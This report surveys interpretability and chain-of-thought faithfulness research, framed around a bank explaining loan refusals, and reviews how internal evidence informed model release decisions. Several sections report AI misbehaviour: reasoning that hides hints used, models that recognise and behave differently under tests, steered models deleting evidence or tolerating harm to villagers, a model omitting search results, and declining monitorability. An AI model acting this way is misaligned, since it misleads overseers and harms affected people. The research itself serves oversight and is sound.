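A probe that does well on new texts shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with types of network that predate the Transformer. They trained the networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. In one type of network, a probe could still tell past from present tense in 82.2% of new sentences, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on both tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks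 started with. In a related test, starting with random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 84% to 60%.

An examiner of the bank's language model would face the same difficulty. A probe could probably recover an applicant's sex from the activations, since her first name is in the application, but this would be no evidence that her sex affected the recommendation. To test that, the examiner would have to change the name or alter the activations and see whether the recommendation changes. If the probe fails to recover her sex, the information may still be there in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Probes are also limited to properties that someone has thought to label.

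These limits matter less if the aim is to detect something rather than explain it. Sharkey and colleagues note that a correlation may then be good enough if it still holds on new data. Google DeepMind has deployed probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Using a text's highest-scoring parts instead of its average score helped, because a large amount of harmless text could then no longer dilute the score of one harmful passage.

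### Testing what the model uses

Activation patching is a direct test of whether a component matters to an output. It takes two texts for which the model should behave differently. One could be the familiar sentence, in which John gives the drink and the answer is "Mary". In the altered version Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". A researcher runs the model on the familiar sentence, saves the activation of one component, such as an attention head, and pastes it in while the model processes the altered sentence. The effect of component $k$ is

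$$\Delta_k = F\big(x_{\text{alt}};\ a_k \leftarrow a_k(x_{\text{clean}})\big) - F(x_{\text{alt}})$$

Here $F$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and the arrow stands for the paste. Suppose $F$ is 3 for the familiar sentence and −3 for the altered one. If pasting one head's activation raises $F$ from −3 to −1, then $\Delta_k$ is 2, and pasting this head alone restores a third of the difference between the two sentences.

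A large effect shows that the activation can change the answer, which a probe cannot show. But the finding applies only to the difference between the two texts. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, patching between questions about the capitals of France and Italy can reveal what makes the model answer "Paris" rather than "Rome", but not what makes it name a city at all. Similarly, a head that makes GPT-2 small predict a name after "gave a drink to" does the same in both sentences, so patching it would have almost no effect.

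Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of altered text can change the result, and that measuring probabilities instead of logits can change which components rank highest. For example, if the model already gives "Mary" a probability of 99%, a head that further raises the logit for "Mary" barely changes that probability. A pasted activation can also put the model into a state that no real text would produce. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with several kinds of altered text and report how much the results vary. Even then, a small effect does not prove that a component is irrelevant, because other components may take over its function, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

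Each patch needs its own run of the model. That is no trouble with the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but it becomes very expensive with millions of components. Researchers can estimate all the effects together with a gradient, which measures how $F$ responds to tiny changes in each activation:

$$\Delta_k \approx \big(a_k(x_{\text{clean}}) - a_k(x_{\text{alt}})\big) \cdot \nabla_{a_k} F(x_{\text{alt}})$$

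The estimate is accurate only if $F$ changes at a steady rate between the two activations. It is most useful for choosing which components to patch properly.

### From components to a circuit

Patching heads one by one shows which heads matter, but not how they work together. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit behind "Mary" by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly changed the scores of the two names, and found the copying heads. Next they looked for earlier heads that influenced where the copying heads directed their attention, and then for the heads that supplied those earlier heads with information about the repeated name. This required a finer kind of patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another.

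After finding a circuit, a researcher still has to work out what each part does, usually by guessing and then designing an experiment that could prove the guess wrong. The finished circuit should also pass three tests that Wang and colleagues used in 2022 and later studies adopted. It should be faithful, which they define as reproducing the full model's behaviour when run alone. It should also be complete, including everything important to that behaviour, and minimal, containing nothing unnecessary. Software can now do much of the patching, but according to Sharkey and colleagues it does not identify what the parts do.

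Even careful studies of circuits, the parts of a model thought to produce a particular behaviour, may have problems. A circuit's measured faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour, depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model, for instance whether they set the other activations to zero or to an average. A circuit can also match the model well on average but poorly on individual texts. This would be a serious weakness if a bank used a circuit to explain why it refused an application, because the applicant needs to know what happened in her case. Analysts also sometimes find different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

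Researchers have also mostly chosen behaviours that looked easy to study. Sharkey and colleagues compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, and report that attempts on less carefully chosen behaviours have been less successful. The "Mary" sentence has two names and one obviously right answer, and researchers can generate thousands of sentences in the same form. It's hard to say what an equivalent example would be for a behaviour like recommending that a loan be refused.

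### Splitting activations into features

Attention heads and single neurons are also awkward units of explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because only a few features are active at a time, so each can have its own direction in activation space without interfering too much with the others.

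Sparse autoencoders, such as the one that OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona", try to recover these directions. A typical one takes an activation vector $a$, computes a much longer list of feature activities $f$, and uses these to rebuild the original vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ to minimise

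$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

People or other language models name the autoencoder's features by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active and suggesting what those texts have in common. This method can be badly misleading. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Researchers have also found convincing meanings for directions they picked arbitrarily. A better test is to use the proposed name to predict when the feature will be active on new texts. The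 test should also look for texts on which the feature is inactive when its name suggests it should be active. For instance, a feature for debt may be inactive on a passage about a mortgage because a narrower feature for mortgages is active instead.

The rebuilt vector also loses information, sometimes a lot of it. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Describing all 16 million features would therefore still leave out some of what the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that the missing part is not just random noise, so it may contain structure that the method systematically misses.

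The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. One study found good features for refusing harmful requests when it trained autoencoders on chat conversations, but not when it trained them on general text. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. But the method sometimes works very well. In a test of whether sentences were grammatically acceptable, researchers found a single feature that was more accurate than the dataset's official labels.

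### Attribution graphs and steering

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computes them. A transcoder goes a step further. It receives the input of a feed-forward block and learns to predict the block's output through sparse features, so researchers can put it in the block's place and trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers. If feature $s$ has activity $f_s$, its direct contribution to feature $t$ is

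$$c_{s \to t} = f_s \, w_{st}$$

where $w_{st}$ combines the transcoders' weights with the routes that the attention heads provide between them. An attribution graph shows the largest of these contributions for one text, from the input tokens through the features to the output. (It has little in common with Walker and Ewetz's graphs, which connect only tokens and leave out everything inside the model.)

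Researchers at Anthropic applied this method to their model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the line. In one poem, the planned word was "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for that word, the model instead wrote a line ending in "habit".

This experiment is an example of steering, which tests a feature by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it:

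$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, with negative values weakening the feature. If the output changes as expected from the feature's name, that is evidence for the name that a list of example texts cannot provide. But strong steering may have effects that never occur in normal use, so weakening a feature where it is naturally active, as in the poem, is more informative. OpenAI's persona study both strengthened and weakened features. Lan and colleagues add that steering may work less well on texts unlike those used to develop it, so researchers should test it on varied material.

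Attribution graphs leave much unexplained. The transcoders do not reproduce the blocks exactly, so the graph has to include error terms that affect the result but that no one can interpret. The method also takes the attention heads' shares as given, so a graph would not explain why the copying heads in the "Mary" sentence put their share on "Mary" and not on "John", which is the most important question about that sentence. Each graph covers only one text, and researchers remove most of the connections to make it readable. Anthropic's team judged that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

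### How much these methods can cover

Researchers can now examine the internal workings of even very large models. They have trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, and Google runs probes on Gemini. But when Sharkey and colleagues published their review in September 2025, they knew of no public attempt to apply sparse autoencoders or similar methods to every part of a model. Orgad and colleagues observe that many studies of mechanisms still examine the prediction of a single next token, while people use these models to produce long texts. Most methods also require a model's weights, so outside researchers mainly study models whose developers have published the weights.

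Sparse autoencoders have disappointed some of their early supporters. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on their features did worse than ordinary probes at spotting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team gave the technique a lower priority. The result makes sense because an ordinary probe learns from examples of what it should find, while an autoencoder is trained to split up the activations without information about which distinction will matter. The same property makes autoencoders useful for finding problems that nobody has thought of, since no one could have trained a probe for the "toxic persona" before suspecting that it existed. An examiner who already knows what to look for should probably start with a probe, and one who doesn't has more reason to use an autoencoder.

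Researchers are also trying to avoid the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Some split up the weights instead of the activations, because the weights implement the mechanism. Others train models to be easier to take apart from the start, for example by allowing only a few components to be active at once. Sharkey and colleagues report that many such models have performed worse than ordinary ones, and that superposition has tended to return.

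A quicker approach is to ask a language model what an activation means. Researchers insert the activation into a new run of the model, with a prompt that leads the model to describe it. This gives a readable answer without requiring researchers to label examples or interpret thousands of features. But they still need to test the answer as they would any other hypothesis about what the activation does.

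## Can a model's own account of its reasoning serve as the explanation?

A language model can easily produce plain-English reasons for anything it recommends, and researchers often treat this text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built on chains of thought, 244 also regarded them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

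A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a sentence such as "her repayments take up half her income" can affect the recommendation that follows. A justification requested afterwards can't have affected a recommendation the model had already made. It could still be accurate, because the model can draw on the application and its earlier activations while writing it. But the model could also write a convincing justification without using that information.

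### A sum explained the wrong way

Anthropic's researchers have compared one such justification with what happened inside the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had worked this out, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The model's activations suggested a different procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two calculations that run in parallel. One estimates the sum. The other works out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, and no step corresponds to carrying the 1.

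Anthropic suggests this happens because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide. Its explanation therefore may not match its method. The same could happen with loans, since a model that has read many refusal letters can write a good one whatever led to its recommendation.

The model's schoolbook account of its addition is plausible but doesn't faithfully describe how it computed the sum. This hardly matters for a sum, because anyone can check the answer, but there is no known correct answer to check a loan refusal against.

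One sum is a small sample, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Models can also sometimes report their internal states accurately. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into models and asked them about their internal states. In some circumstances, the models noticed the concept and named it correctly. The researchers needed the insertion because conversation alone isn't enough to distinguish real introspection from plausible invention. A bank that only asks a model for its reasons therefore can't tell which one it is getting.

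### How often does the written reasoning mention a hint?

A chain of thought has a better claim to be an explanation, since it can influence the answer. But it may leave out other things that did. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared a model's answer to the plain question with its answer when the prompt also contained a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who later repeated the test on other models, lists six kinds of hint:

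- someone's opinion about the right answer
- a claim that the model had given this answer before
- a visual pattern that singles out one option
- data attached to the question that seem to include the answer
- a sign of which answer the automatic grader expects
- an answer that supposedly came from unauthorised access

If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged this:

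$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

According to Young, when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. The rate was 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China. Chains of thought that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long account is not necessarily complete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

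These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In Young's test, R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases. He suggests that his figure is higher because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the language model he used as a judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgement.

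Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, and hints changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, with no strong relationship to model size. The results also depended heavily on how the same texts were scored. When a hint quoted a professor's opinion, one scoring method counted 97.3% of cases as acknowledging it and another only 53.9%. The more generous method began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", while the stricter one checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The two can disagree because a model may mention the professor but give other reasons for its answer.

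The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their chains of thought. A keyword search, which Young warns is approximate, found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young sees this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler possible explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, the applicant is likely to see only the answer. Developers of many recent models also show outsiders a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original text.

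Some researchers object to the test itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint makes a model consider option B more carefully, and the model then finds a good argument for B and relies on it. The written argument did lead to the answer, even though it leaves out the hint's role. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a partial account, but if a bank employee had left a note in the file recommending refusal, the applicant would want to know about the note as well as the arguments that followed it.

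### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The hints in Anthropic's test were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything. Harder tasks may be different. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies, universities and institutes give a reason based on how Transformers work.

While a Transformer computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model outputs it as a token and then takes that token as input. Any long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. People can usually read that text because models learned from human writing, but the Transformer's design doesn't guarantee that they can.

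Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without written reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to write its reasoning down. Their argument applies mainly to the first kind, and even there the text may include only part of the reasoning that mattered. They therefore recommend using chains of thought for monitoring, in which software reads them and flags suspicious cases, rather than as complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits monitorability into legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

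METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked the argument by making the hints harder. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) used maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. The researchers then added one of 131 hints, such as a line of code that gave the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the hint.

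Some clues were too complex for the models to use without written reasoning. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. An automatic detector, given the problem and the model's text but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a complex clue. It did almost as well with simple clues, even though the reasoning often didn't mention them.

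METR's result relies on a looser standard than Anthropic's. In one of METR's invented examples, a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes METR's relaxed test because it includes every step, even though the claim about the dream is false. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, models did not do so reliably, even with complex clues. A monitor would probably notice something wrong with the claim about the dream, but an applicant who received a similar account of why she was refused would be misled about where a figure came from.

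The detector also raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the runs without a clue. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, it would flag about 99 of them along with 376 that did not, so roughly four in five flags would be wrong. This may be acceptable if someone reviews every flag, but not if people treat the flags as final. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

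In lending, the results are probably most reassuring about tasks such as a long calculation from several bank statements, which a model may be unable to do without writing out the steps. They are less reassuring about the influence of a surname or postcode. A model can react to a name without any written steps, so the chain of thought may be least informative about the kind of influence that someone alleging discrimination would need to show.

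### Monitorability has recently declined

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that chains of thought might not stay this informative, because new training methods or model designs could change them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought (*Safety overview*, 2026). The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, across most output lengths.

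The findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, which isn't how a bank would use it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and reports that the model breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But OpenAI also concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

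Astra's design may worsen the problem in later models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers several times before writing a token. Such a model can complete more steps without writing anything, which weakens the argument that long reasoning has to appear in the text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune were worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting and extending the technique.

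A bank therefore can't assume that a finding about one model's chains of thought will apply to the next version. It would have to test again after each update.

### Could the bank send the model's reasons to the applicant?

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires the bank to explain what it actually applied in making the decision, and a justification that the model writes afterwards is weak evidence of that. If the bank has no other evidence, it can't honestly tell the applicant that the justification gives the real reasons. Article 86 of the AI Act is worded more loosely, but reasons that played no part in the decision wouldn't satisfy it either.

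A chain of thought is better evidence, but the measured rates are averages. If a bank showed that its model's reasoning acknowledged the important influences in 90% of cases, one applicant in ten would still get an incomplete account, and neither the applicant nor the bank would know which accounts were incomplete. The omissions also might not be random. In Young's test, models acknowledged a hint about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any text hint. A record of an earlier automated refusal in an applicant's file could work much like that hint. Nobody has shown that the rates for exam questions apply to loan decisions, but they give the bank a reason to check.

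The bank can treat the model's reasons as hypotheses and test them with counterfactuals. It should also test factors the text did not mention, such as the record of the earlier refusal. If removing that record changes the recommendation but lowering the debt cited in the text does not, the record explains the recommendation better than the model's stated reason does. The bank would then base its letter to the applicant on the test results rather than on the generated text.

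The bank could also arrange the process so that the written reasoning determines the result. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the software got from the translated question to the answer. But the translation can still be wrong, and the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be written as a program.

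A generated justification can still help an applicant if it contains facts she can check. If it lists three loans and she has only two, she has found an error worth reporting, whether or not the number of loans affected the recommendation. But the bank should describe the text as the model's argument for refusal, not as the reason for it.

### Records of what an agent did

Suppose the bank now uses an AI agent, a language model that can call other software and act on the results. The agent looks up the applicant's credit file, runs an affordability calculator, recommends refusal and, after an employee approves, sends the letter. An explanation of the model's last output would miss most of what happened. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed, that understanding an agent usually requires asking why it took a whole sequence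 of actions.

Suppose the agent retrieved the file of someone else with the applicant's name, who has two unpaid loans. In its chain of thought, the agent writes that the applicant has two unpaid loans and should therefore be refused. This could be a perfectly faithful account of the model's reasoning, but it wouldn't reveal the mistake. A log of the lookup would, because it would contain the other person's date of birth.

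| Step | What the log should contain | What someone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file lookup | The request and the file that came back | Whether the file belongs to the applicant |
| Affordability calculator | The figures entered and the result | Whether the figures match her documents |
| Recommendation | The full input, the model version and the output | Whether a changed input gives another result |
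| Employee's approval | Who approved it, when, and what they could see | Whether a person really reviewed the case |
| Refusal letter | The text sent | Whether its reasons fit the earlier entries |

Unlike a chain of thought, the approval entry records how the employee behaved, which also matters for the applicant's legal position. If employees approve nearly every refusal within a few seconds, she can argue that the decision was automated in the sense of the SCHUFA judgment.

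Syed and colleagues say that the GDPR and the AI Act mostly concern systems and decisions, rather than readable transcripts of an agent's reasoning. They expect compliance for agents to depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting a chain of thought, though they say standard formats for logging this information are unfinished. This is their reading of the law, not a court's, but it fits the Dun & Bradstreet judgment quite well, since what the agent retrieved and calculated is part of the bank's procedure.

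Logs are more reliable than a model's own account only if separate software records the events as they happen. If the agent writes its own summary, that summary may be as inaccurate as any other justification. The log must also include what each tool returned, because a record that the agent opened a credit file wouldn't show that it opened the wrong one. This puts a lot of personal data in one place, so the bank has to restrict who can read it.

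Even a complete log doesn't show how the model got from the application to the recommendation. The bank can use the stored input to test which facts made a difference, but it would need someone with access to the model's activations to find out how.

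## How have developers used evidence from inside models in release decisions?

Developers can examine a model's activations before anyone outside the company has used it. Anthropic has published some of its findings from this work in system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that accompany Claude releases. These findings have mostly affected how much the company trusts its other tests. It is harder to show that they have changed a release decision.

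### Looking for a fault that someone planted

If an examiner finds nothing wrong inside a model, either the model is sound or the method is poor. Researchers can test the method by training a fault into a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025, giving teams different access to a model and asking them to find an objective that had been trained into it.

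The search is testable because the objective was planted, so the right answer is known. A team can fail by missing the objective or by confidently reporting one that nobody planted. With an ordinary model, both mistakes could go unnoticed. Giving the teams different access also helps show how useful that access is. If people who can study a model's internals do no better than people who can only prompt it, the extra access was of little use for finding that fault.

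Methods that succeed in such an experiment may not work on a model being considered for release. The searchers know there is something to find, and an objective that researchers trained in deliberately may leave clearer traces than one that arose by accident. The experiment helps a developer decide whether to rely on these methods when it examines a model it wants to sell.

### Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

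Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that offer a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files while nobody is monitoring. The model did nothing unethical in any of them, but over 80% of its answers included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

A perfect score could therefore mean that the model behaves well, or only that it behaves well when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also cautioned that the model's low rates of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*.

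Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal features at different points in training. Four features had become more active on tests for misbehaviour, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that these features responded to emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. The comparison also showed that a feature for harmful AI characters with a mystical manner had become less active, which suggests that training had improved the model's behaviour in other ways.

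The researchers then exaggerated the differences between the new model and an older one, either an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 or its predecessor, Sonnet 4. For each possible next token, they replaced the new model's logit with

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and $\alpha = -1$ gives the old one. With $\alpha = 1$, a token with a logit of 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets a logit of 3. The exaggerated model described the scenarios as tests more often and earlier. In one case it did so when the real Sonnet 4.5 had not, so Sonnet 4.5 may have been close to doing the same.

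### What happened when researchers suppressed the recognition

Neither comparison shows that recognising a test changes what the model does. To find out whether it does, the researchers chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent such recognition. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from contrasting prompts. For example, subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario" gives a direction for fiction as opposed to reality. The researchers then steered the model away from these directions at every token and ran the tests again.

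| Test | Unaltered model: answers that mention a test | Unaltered model: misbehaviour | Misbehaviour after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0–5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Strong steering can damage a model, so the researchers also tried ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. None led to misbehaviour, which makes it unlikely that damage alone explains the 8–9%. The figures for research sabotage are much weaker evidence, because a single run in 50 is 2%.

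One of the honeypots involved a company that had shared confidential techniques with students. The model, playing the company's AI assistant, could delete the evidence during a maintenance window that left no log. Sonnet 4.5 refused, and its answer did not mention a test. When a direction for "testing" was suppressed, it deleted the evidence. A model's recognition that it is being tested may therefore influence its behaviour without appearing in anything it writes.

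Anthropic interprets this example cautiously because the altered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual even when Claude models misbehave in such tests. The steering may have damaged its reasoning somewhat, or pushed it into doing whatever the scenario made possible. A direction might also combine recognition of tests with something closer to ethics, so that suppressing one weakens the other. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the prompts used to derive the four paired directions do not mention good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out.

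The researchers also checked whether the four features that had grown in training mattered without steering. They ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each honeypot and looked at the runs in which it did not mention a test. The features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of these runs would go wrong. Recognition therefore explained only a small part of the difference between good and bad runs.

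### How far could Anthropic still trust the ordinary tests?

The experiment made the score of zero harder to trust, but it did not provide a corrected score. An altered model misbehaved 8–9% of the time under the most effective of the directions, at a strength the researchers tuned by trial and error. That rate does not show how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

Anthropic relied instead on a comparison with Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests. Sonnet 4.5 did better than this even with its recognition of tests suppressed. The comparison may understate the improvement, because Sonnet 4 was tested without suppression and might have done worse with it. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in more of the honeypots than Sonnet 4 when some directions were suppressed. Anthropic concludes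 that recognising tests probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, but not all of it.

Longer tests gave a similar result. Another model acted as an auditor and led Sonnet 4.5 through 50 scenarios. In one, a mine sometimes let water containing mercury and arsenic reach three villages. The unaltered model said the scenario looked like a test and refused to take part. When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of "fake or suspicious content", it kept the mine running and described the villagers' health as a "manageable trade-off". Suppressing several of these representations made such behaviour more common, but never more than in Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. When the model misbehaved, it was mostly following harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own.

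Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and judged that it was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems so far. Evidence from inside the model supported this judgment by suggesting that its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising tests. Sonnet 4.5 also did better than its predecessor on ordinary tests, though its scores of zero probably made it look better than it was. The investigation's conclusions don't include a rate of misbehaviour that would have counted against a release, so it's hard to tell what the evidence could have changed. Apollo's warning was about the model's behaviour, so it is not an independent check of the suppression experiment.

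Anthropic did change what it reported about the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model recognised tests. In a passage from the Haiku card that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the company declines to report full results from scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. The model often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the scenarios when it did not write this. The company therefore no longer trusted the tests to show what the model would do in a real situation. Its evidence was mainly the model's written output, from which it inferred that the model also recognised tests without saying so.

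### What later system cards added

In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used internal evidence to investigate behaviour that researchers had already noticed. They had given the model a search tool and inserted fake results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model left this out of its answer. According to the blog dave-engineer (2025), Anthropic called this the most concerning example of deception-related behaviour it saw during training. The card follows up with an analysis of which features were active, and has a section on the "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If the same feature is active both when the model plays a role and when it deceives a user, that feature alone cannot show which is happening.

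For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tried several methods as practical tools, including attribution graphs, autoencoder features and "activation oracles", which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers again suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes their finding that the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from an operator and to help with misuse, with limited effects elsewhere.

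Anthropic gives two readings of this. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Alternatively, asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. thezvi objects that it should not be so hard to tell which reading is right. Any company with a popular chatbot receives genuine attempts at misuse, and could check whether the same features are active on them. If they are, the second reading becomes more plausible. thezvi also notes that steering reduced what the model wrote about tests but may have had little effect on recognition it didn't write down. If so, the experiment underestimates how much the recognition matters.

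In April 2026, the card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a broader use of such methods. *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's summary of that part of the card, explains that researchers trained an autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered most to an output. Some of these features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The card for Claude Opus 4.7, published later that month, refers to this work for its own method.

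These analyses can also help explain misbehavior that ordinary tests have already found. The card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic adds that its analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it carries them out. If that is right, teaching the model which actions are forbidden is unlikely to be enough, because it already has that information. But "aware" is an interpretation of what researchers found in the activations, and, as with probes, the information may be present without affecting what the model does.

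In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest, and the company treats this as a trend to watch. It is still a serious limitation for anyone who relies on test scores, because a model whose activations differ systematically between tests and real use could in principle also behave differently, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

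### A list of words the model might say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published the Jacobian lens, a tool that describes activations without a sparse autoencoder (Gurnee et al., *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It takes the vector at a position in a middle layer and lists the words that this vector tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text.

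To build the lens for layer $\ell$, the researchers measure how a small change in a vector there would change the final layer's vectors at the same and later positions. They average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying it by $J_\ell$ gives a rough prediction of its effect on the final layer. The model's own last matrix, $W_U$, then turns this into a score for each token:

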